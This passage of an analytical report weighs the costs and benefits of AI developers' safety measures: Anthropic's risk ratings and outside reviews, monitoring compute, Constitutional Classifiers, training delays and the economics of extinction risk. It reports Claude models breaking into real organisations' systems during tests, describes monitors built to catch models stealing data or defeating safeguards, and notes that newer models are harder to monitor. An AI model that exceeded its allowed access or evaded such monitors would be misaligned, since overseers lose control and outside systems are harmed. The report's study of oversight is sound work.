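Anthropic doesn't list profit among the benefits, and treats commercial success as a means of staying competitive and so of doing good. This argument is convenient for a company with products to sell, because almost any release that helps it keep up with rivals also helps to preserve the listed benefits. Anthropic does say that it should not preserve its position "at all costs", but doesn't say what would be too much to sacrifice for it.

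Anthropic's judgement also makes no distinction between the people who benefit and those who would be harmed. A pandemic would kill many people who had never used Claude and had no stake in the company.

The test's most serious gap for making decisions is its choice of alternative. Anthropic compares continuing as a frontier company with ceasing to be one, but not with releasing a model three months later or adding another safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's presence at the frontier brings benefits of $50 billion a year and expected harm of $10 billion. It passes the test by $40 billion. If holding each model back for three months would reduce annual benefits by $2 billion and expected harm by $5 billion, the delay would be worth $3 billion a year, but Anthropic would pass the test without it.

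Anthropic makes narrower comparisons elsewhere. In a May entry in its safety roadmap, it moved the target date for one phase of its "moonshot" security research from May to September. It judged that using the same resources for a goal called "Leveling up across the board" would bring greater safety benefits. Anthropic gave no figures, but unlike the test in the risk report, this decision compared two real uses of the same resources.

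### Why the ratings rose in August

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were meant to run in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet.

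Anthropic wrote that, despite the incidents, its arguments would probably still support a risk rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. thezvi objects that Anthropic also rates the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

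Anthropic had been more confident in April, when it concluded that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, explains that this conclusion relied on the argument that Anthropic's tests would probably have detected a model that was consistently pursuing bad goals. The hacking incidents show that Anthropic can miss serious behaviour in its own records, though they don't show that any model was consistently pursuing bad goals.

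Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents, and disclosed them in July. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

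In its February report, which was mainly about Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that affected users would report many highly consequential incidents to it even where it did no monitoring. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, though it happened in a test and may not have been serious enough to count as highly consequential. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. That is somewhat reassuring about how many incidents there are, but not about how quickly Anthropic finds them.

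A separate mistake led Anthropic to revise one of the ratings behind its February verdict. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters. About 50,000 people took part, according to thezvi. Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

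For automated R&D, the August evidence included a new test of whether models could diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company also said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

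### The benefits in August

In February, Anthropic said that if risks rose, its case for continuing AI development might have to rely more on the benefits. In August it updated the list. According to thezvi's summary, the new examples included a long delay to the general release of Mythos Preview, limits on the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for state safety laws, and work on the character and welfare of its models. Anthropic again concluded that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test.

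Anthropic updated its examples of benefits, but thezvi describes no attempt to work out how much more benefit the higher risk ratings called for, or whether the new examples supplied it. Without a scale for either benefits or risks, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have worked this out.

Some of the examples also risk double counting. Delaying Mythos Preview reduced a danger that Anthropic had created by building the model, so that reduction should already appear in a lower risk rating. The same applies to the strong safeguards that Anthropic also lists. The delay and the safeguards are separate benefits only to the extent that they lead other developers to be more careful, and evidence of that effect would be the most useful.

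### What outside reviewers found

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of that section of the February report but not with its argument. METR explains that most of Anthropic's tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic argued from the survey that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of its automating R&D in any field was therefore very low.

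METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

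METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. The new test in August also fits METR's advice to look for evidence beyond surveys, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for adding it.

METR also examined the August chapter on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In October, thezvi summarised METR's position as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

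These reviews covered individual risks, not the benefits or the final verdict. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able since April to request an external review of the reports, but did not do so for the August report. He sees both sides of the argument about whether Anthropic does more good than harm, but says of the company's own answer, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this."

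Anthropic's financial interest in the answer has since grown. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, released a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

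According to thezvi, the sacrifices Amodei listed in his reply to Nathan Calvin also included refusing to sell to companies based in China and contributing 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. A societal test requires knowing how much everyone else gained from such decisions, as well as what Anthropic gave up.

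## What safety measures cost the developer

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't, and that events sometimes force the decision. Neither estimates how much Anthropic gave up, and the basic rule from the start of this report can't be applied without that estimate.

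Developers have published figures for some of their costs, though few are in money.

| Cost | Best figure | Who measured it | Main thing left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute monitored | OpenAI | How much inference the company monitors |
| Compute for safety research | About 6% of AI research compute in one week | Anthropic | Staff, and compute used outside research |
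| Staff | About 150 engineers moved in August 2026, and more since | Anthropic | The value of the work they gave up |
| Delay | At least six weeks for one training run | Anthropic | The cost in money |
| Lost sales | 5% to 7% of revenue at stake | Anthropic | How much of it better enforcement would remove |
| Lost capability | From almost nothing to roughly 30 points on reasoning tests | Academic researchers | The largest commercial models |
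| Administration | None found | | |

### Compute for monitoring

OpenAI built a new monitoring system after the Hugging Face incident. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute, to examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI estimates that the system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, and says the figure varies substantially between workloads.

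If a developer can't get more chips, a 20% monitoring overhead reduces useful output by about 17%, not 20%. For example, a developer with 1,200 chips could use all of them for useful work without monitoring, but with it, 1,000 do useful work and 200 run the monitoring. If only half of the useful work needs monitoring, the overhead is 10% and output falls by about 9%. In either case, the developer loses less if some chips would otherwise have been idle.

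OpenAI's monitoring system first covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools such as a program for running code. In August the company added all of Astra's other work with tools. It later extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says came "with significant compute cost". OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the monitored uses take in total, so outsiders can't convert the 20% into dollars.

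Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If $3 billion of that went to inference that needed monitoring, monitoring it at OpenAI's rate would have cost another $600 million, or almost 4% of Anthropic's revenue for the period. The $3 billion is a guess, and Anthropic's monitoring may be cheaper or more expensive than OpenAI's.

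The 20% figure also excludes staff time. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm can therefore interrupt staff and stop a legitimate training run, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often that happens.

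Monitoring may catch less even if a developer devotes the same proportion of compute to it, because newer models can be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports, for example, that Astra is less "monitorable" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How engineering lowers the cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a safeguard whose overhead has fallen. Anthropic trains these jailbreak filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues tested the first version on a Claude model in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The filters cut the success rate of a set of artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

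Anthropic described a successor in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues. A cheap first stage screens every exchange, partly by using signals the model has already computed while writing its answer, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The design is similar to that of OpenAI's monitor, and it saves money because nearly all traffic is harmless.

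| | First version | Successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra inference compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Useful output with fixed capacity | 81% | 99% |
| Harmless requests refused, per million | About 3,800 | About 500 |

The figures in the last row allow only a rough comparison. The first version's figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations. That figure is an increase in refusals, while the successor's is a refusal rate on live traffic. Anthropic also measured both systems itself. But the fall in compute is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

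OpenAI's monitor does a harder task than the classifiers, so these numbers don't show that OpenAI is wasting 19 points of overhead. The classifiers look for particular kinds of dangerous content in a conversation, while the monitor has to detect whether a model that is running code for hours is trying to steal data or defeat a safeguard.

A review shouldn't treat today's overhead as permanent. If Anthropic had rejected classifiers in 2025 because an overhead of 23.7% was too high, it might never have learned how to run them for 1%. A developer considering a new safeguard should therefore estimate its cost over several years, including the engineering needed to reduce the overhead. It also shouldn't wait for someone else to do that engineering, since the harm it wants to prevent could happen in the meantime.

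Getting a filter right can be expensive even if running it is cheap. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for them, according to Amodei's essay, as reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The delayed sales could easily cost more than the chips that run the classifiers.

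### The research budget

Anthropic disclosed in September that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research in a sample week in July. Reuters reporters Wang and Soni noted that the company's draft share prospectus for investors did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. They don't say what Anthropic counted as safety work. The percentage could vary greatly with the definition, which might cover only alignment research or also include testing models before release.

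The percentage also depends on what else was running that week. Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 chips for research, 60 of them for safety work. If it then stopped using 400 chips for other work, safety's share would rise from 6% to 10% with no increase in safety work. Anthropic's later decision to delay a large training run could have this effect, so a higher percentage next time wouldn't necessarily mean it was doing more safety work.

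In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI's risks. That could be consistent with the 6%, because some safety research needs many people and few chips, and because he also includes work on regulation. But a reader who knew only the essay would probably have guessed a higher number. It would help if Anthropic also published the share of staff time spent on this work.

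Other developers haven't offered a good comparison with Anthropic's 6%. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The figures can't be used to tell which company does more, because OpenAI's was a promise about a fixed stock of compute and Anthropic's is a measurement of a week's use.

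In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It said the returns on its safety investments were unclear, but that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI systems. Companies include warnings in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so "unclear" doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic expects a loss. The filing leaves investors to judge these returns without knowing how much Anthropic invests in safety.

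Money was probably not Anthropic's tightest constraint. thezvi notes that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, though it also had very large future computing bills. The company can't quickly use that cash to add chips or experienced researchers, so even if it published its total safety spending, the figure wouldn't show what other work it gave up.

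Anthropic is allowed to spend money on safety work even when doing so loses money for stockholders. The company explains on the cover of its public prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that as a public benefit corporation it must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty doesn't specify an amount for such spending.

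### Staff

In August Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It has since moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The August and later counts may overlap, so adding them could overstate the number of staff moved.

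Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's account of the filing, so the 150 engineers are a little under 3% of the company. Anthropic mainly gives up the product work they would have done if it hadn't moved them.

The value of the features the company delayed would be a better measure of what that work cost than revenue per employee. Revenue per employee was about $6.6 million a year, which would put the cost of moving 150 people at almost $1 billion a year. But that figure is an average, and most of the revenue would continue if 150 engineers changed jobs, because customers are paying for models that already exist.

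If Anthropic could hire replacements, it would lose no more than what they cost. At a hypothetical $1 million a year each, including recruitment and equipment, 150 replacements would cost $150 million a year. This limit applies only after the replacements have started and learned the job. For the first few months, the company loses the work itself, and it may be unable to replace its most experienced people at any reasonable salary.

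The new security work also slows staff who haven't moved to it. Anthropic now requires staff to use computing clusters with tightly restricted access when they train or run its most sensitive models. A researcher who used to start an experiment in a few minutes may now need permission, and chips reserved for sensitive work may sit idle when other teams could use them. Neither the delay nor the idle chips would appear as safety spending in the company's accounts.

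### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic has accepted several kinds of delay. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, it suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises (NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. It also postponed pretraining a new model from November to January, which Amodei said was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

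When a safety measure delays a new model, the developer loses the difference between what it would have earned with the new model and what it earns without it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or $5.6 billion a month. A month's delay would lose the company less than that, because customers would keep paying for the old models.

Suppose the new model would add 10%, or $560 million, to monthly revenue, and that serving customers would cost half of this. The model would then add $280 million a month in profit. The 10% is invented but not outlandish, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in that quarter, about 13% a month, although not all of this growth came from new models.

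The effect of a month's delay on the $280 million depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the developer expects to sell the model for 12 months and discounts money received a year later by about 10%.

| What the delay does | Cost | Fall in the chance of a $10 billion harm needed to justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 months of sales happen one month later | About $27 million | 0.27 percentage points |
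| A successor arrives on schedule, so the model sells for only 11 months | $280 million | 2.8 points |
| As above, and a rival also takes customers worth $20 million a month in profit for those 11 months | $500 million | 5 points |

In the first row, the developer postpones revenue and loses only the value of having it sooner, while in the second it permanently loses a month's revenue. The four-week delay therefore costs about ten times as much in the second row, even though the safety work takes just as long in both. A review that records only "one month's delay" omits the most important fact, which is whether the revenue is postponed or lost.

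Anthropic's six-week delay could fit any of the three rows, since the company warned in its filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Some details suggest the cost will be towards the lower end. Smaller research projects are continuing and should make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The chips reserved for pretraining can also do other work in the meantime. But Amodei is willing to extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January.

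An earlier delay looks more expensive than the training delay. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes him, compares this with the autumn, when Claude Opus 5.5 and other products came out before the share sale. The training delay didn't stop any of those launches, and its commercial cost will come later, when the next model would otherwise have been ready.

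Tech Trenches also points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't confirm when pretraining starts. He believes Anthropic did delay something, because the company also mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That seems right, but it confirms only that there was a delay, not how much it cost.

The change in Anthropic's share price doesn't show how much the delay cost either. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay was reported, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors thought the delay would cost nothing.

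A developer can also limit how it uses a finished model. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety and security research. If the new model would speed up capabilities research by 10% compared with the previous one, the company would do 14 days of work during the wait instead of 15.4, a loss of 1.4 days. If the new model would double the speed, the loss would be 14 days. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would mean losing 6 to 9 days of progress in the first case and 60 to 90 days in the second. The loss grows as models get better at research, which is also when the wait is most needed.

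Delays and compute costs can overlap. If monitoring takes chips away from training and so delays the next model by a month, the developer should count either the value of the chips or the cost of the delay. Counting both would overstate the cost of monitoring.

### Lost sales and administration

Safety rules can also require a company to turn customers away. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. First-half and third-quarter revenue add up to about $33 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from them while it investigates. It expects their share to fall as enforcement improves, but says the effect on revenue and growth is uncertain.

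This is the clearest dollar figure for what stricter enforcement might cost, though it is probably too high as an estimate of safety costs. Some of these customers broke commercial terms and may have posed no danger. Others might stay and obey the rules if Anthropic caught them earlier. Cutting customers off would also free up chips that Anthropic could use to serve others when demand exceeds its capacity.

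The figure leaves out honest customers who go elsewhere because Claude refused a harmless request or an identity check took too long. A company can count the accounts it closes much more easily than the ones people never open, so finance departments may notice only the losses from closed accounts. The losses from unopened accounts may matter more for safeguards that affect everyone.

Administrative costs are even harder to estimate. Anthropic has to write risk reports, keep records and answer reviewers' questions. It has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". thezvi argues that developers stop short of full access because they have intellectual property to protect, which makes the arrangement "expensive and annoying". If that is right, an evaluator's fee would be a smaller part of the cost than either staff time or the risk of leaking a trade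 secret.

Anthropic would have to do some of this work whether or not it added a new safeguard. In October, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, sent the company a formal demand for information about safety and security, which it must answer. Good records might make the next demand cheaper to answer.

### Lost capability

The safety tax is whatever speed, capability, money or usefulness a developer gives up to make a model safer. Researchers often use the term more narrowly, for the ability a model loses when they train it to refuse dangerous requests. They measure it by giving the model the same mathematics or science tests before and after training.

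Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, compared two sets of safety training examples on a model that had already learned to reason step by step. One set taught the model to think through a harmful request before declining it, and the other taught it to refuse almost at once. The first cut harmful answers by about half and lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by less than 10 percentage points. The second nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by roughly 30 points, a loss that a company selling the model for its reasoning could hardly accept.

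Later work suggests that much of this loss in reasoning ability came from the training method. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) also trained reasoning models to refuse, but they used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. This limits how much safety training can interfere with existing skills. The models became about as safe as models trained in the usual way and lost almost none of their reasoning ability on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

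Safety training can even improve a model's performance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that training models to be both helpful and harmless made small models worse at a range of language tests but made larger ones better at some of them. Because the training also targeted helpfulness, safety doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement.

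These results come from models much smaller than today's frontier models. Frontier developers also mix safety training with other training and can correct a loss of ability before release. I would treat the 30-point loss as a warning about one crude method, not as an estimate of what safety training usually does to a model's abilities. The result showing zero loss is also too optimistic as a general figure, because mathematics tests don't show whether a model has become worse at answering legitimate questions about viruses or computer security.

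In security, limiting a skill that both attackers and defenders use unavoidably takes something from the defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would also stop some agencies and businesses from using it to fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Those users bear part of the loss, and OpenAI loses whatever they would have paid, less anything it earns by giving trusted defenders fuller access. OpenAI can offer that access if it restricts who may use the ability, but not if it trains the ability out of the model.

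### Costs shared with the rest of the business

Many safety measures would be useful even to a company that cared only about profit, so their cost can be what economists call a joint cost, a single expense that produces two or more results and has no part that belongs to only one of them. The standard textbook example is a sheep, which provides both wool and meat. A farmer can work out what the sheep costs, but there is no correct way to divide the cost of its feed between the two.

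Some safety spending also serves commercial purposes. Anthropic assigned 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy together. A more reliable service keeps customers, and better security protects both the public and the company's trade secrets. The delay to pretraining also had a mixed purpose, as Anthropic said in its filing that it wanted stronger protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. The company is also replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, which could save it some licence fees.

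Suppose a security programme costs $90 million a year, and the company would have spent $60 million of that anyway to satisfy business customers. An accountant could reasonably report any of three figures for safety spending.

| Method | Safety's share |
| --- | --- |
| Count the whole programme | $90 million |
| Split it equally between safety and sales | $45 million |
| Count only what the company would not otherwise have spent | $30 million |

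A company can use the first method to look responsible, or the third to reassure investors about costs, without lying in either case. Anthropic has both audiences. thezvi thinks it plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in its prospectus, while Amodei's essays emphasise the sacrifices. Any published total or percentage for safety should come with an explanation of how the company divided its joint costs.

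A reviewer doesn't need this division to decide on a particular measure. When deciding whether to run the whole $90 million programme, the reviewer should compare its full cost with all its benefits, including the sales. If the $60 million version is going ahead anyway, the reviewer should ask whether the extra safety is worth another $30 million.

Safety work can also spare the company a later expense. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". If a model has a 5% chance of needing a $400 million recall, and better testing would halve that chance, the testing saves the company $10 million on average, not counting the harm to the public. A $12 million test would then cost the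 company a net $2 million.

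## Putting a value on the harm avoided

To apply the basic rule, a reviewer has to estimate how much the measure lowers the chance of harm and how much money the harm would cost. Both are harder to estimate than the price of the measure, because the harm has usually never happened.

### How much the measure changes the odds

A developer can measure a safety measure's effect on common harms directly, for example by turning on a new fraud filter for half of its customers and comparing the losses. For a catastrophe, it has to ask experts, or break the event into steps and estimate each one, as Anthropic did for biological weapons. Errors in the step estimates multiply, so if each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

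A safety measure's effect can be harder to estimate than the original risk, because people who want to do harm can try again. Suppose a monitor blocks 90% of dangerous requests in tests. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. If the developer bans the account after the first blocked request, the chance falls to 10%, at least until the person opens another account. So a 90% block rate doesn't mean a 90% fall in risk, and the reviewer has to consider how attackers would respond.

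### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for a small improvement in safety that prevents, on average, one death among them. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million or more. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death. Economists mostly infer it from how people respond to small risks, such as by demanding extra pay for dangerous jobs.

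At $10 million a life, the $10 billion harm in the running example is equivalent to 1,000 deaths. The full monitor lowers the yearly chance of that harm from 2% to 1%, so it prevents an average of 10 deaths a year. It costs $40 million, or $4 million per death prevented, which is less than the $10 million value of a life, so it passes the cost-benefit test.

The result depends on whose willingness to pay the reviewer uses. Poorer people can pay less for safety, so a value based on local incomes would make the same pandemic count for less in a poor country than in a rich one. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people, and at the American value those deaths alone come to $70 trillion, far above the $20 trillion total used in an earlier section. A developer that claims to count the whole world's interests could avoid the disparity between countries by using one value for everyone, but it would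 still have to choose that value.

### A smaller and a larger harm

The size of the harm can reverse the verdict on the monitor even if its effect on the odds stays the same.

| Size of harm | Equivalent deaths | Net benefit of checking only the riskiest requests | Net benefit of checking all requests | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 100 | –$2 million | –$30 million | No monitor |
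| $10 billion | 1,000 | $70 million | $60 million | Small monitor |
| $1 trillion | 100,000 | $7.99 billion | $9.96 billion | Full monitor |

The small monitor is worth buying once the harm exceeds $1.25 billion, and the upgrade to the full one once it exceeds $15 billion.

The size of the harm matters just as much for delay. The most expensive one-month delay in the previous section cost the developer $500 million. To justify that cost, the delay would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion harm by 50 percentage points, but the chance of a $1 trillion harm by only 0.05 points.

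### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the value of a statistical life to the risk that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones reasons that if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. For comparison, the United States gave up almost 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

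His formula for the best level of spending is

s ÷ (1 – s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here, s is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, measured in years of average consumption, is about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000 a year). With deliberately low inputs, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

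In the full model, each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the last. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
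| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

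These shares look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the baseline case, it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The equations in this March 2025 draft seem to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year in what people give up. If they included all ten years in both, the best level of spending in the baseline case would be zero. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases.

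A simpler argument for the 1% doesn't depend on those equations. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk and less than a hundredth of a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those estimates are roughly right, the spending would need to remove only a small fraction of the risk. But the estimates are opinions, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety spending reduces the risk.

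Jones asks about a whole society's budget, which no single company could supply, but a developer can use the same prices to value one measure. There are about 340 million Americans, so a 1-in-100,000 reduction in the chance that all of them die prevents 3,400 deaths on average. At $10 million per death prevented, that is worth $34 billion.

### Growth against extinction

Jones had earlier asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In Jones's model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The results are in slides by Jones (2025).

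If each doubling of income makes people happier by the same amount, they should accept a 33% risk. If each doubling adds less happiness than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or below, because someone who already lives comfortably gains little from another television compared with what they would lose by dying. But if AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they would gain years of life as well as more goods.

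Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a much stricter limit. They assumed that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, and found that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. They also calculated that, even at a risk of about 1%, society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. This figure assumes that the payment would eliminate the risk, which no known safety programme can do.

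Economists using similar methods have found acceptable risks from 0.28% to 33%. Most of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about how much people value extra income and whether AI would lengthen lives. Better tests of AI models would not settle either question. A developer that cites large future benefits to justify a risk should say whether it expects people to become richer or to live longer, since Jones's limit on acceptable risk for cautious people depends on the answer.

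### What delay costs other people

Delaying a model to make it safer also delays its benefits. Suppose a model would help develop a treatment that saves 120 lives a year. If delaying the model by a month delays the treatment by a month, 10 more people die, a loss of $100 million. The delay would have to lower the chance of the $10 billion harm by one percentage point to offset that loss. But new treatments go through years of clinical trials, so a month's delay to the model might delay the treatment by much less.

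The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive now. They have on average about 40 years left, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately lengthens the average life when

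(1 – x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Launching immediately and never launching are not the only choices, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. The online text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Chance of disaster if launched now | Best wait if research cuts the chance by 10% a year | Best wait if research cuts it by 50% a year |
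| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | 6.8 months |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more people from disaster than die of other causes in that year. With 10% yearly progress, waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of disaster is still almost 19%.

The shorter waits in the table are probably too short. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives them 40 more years on average. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual figure is about 0.8%, because most people now alive are young. A short delay would therefore lead to less than a third as many deaths as in his model.

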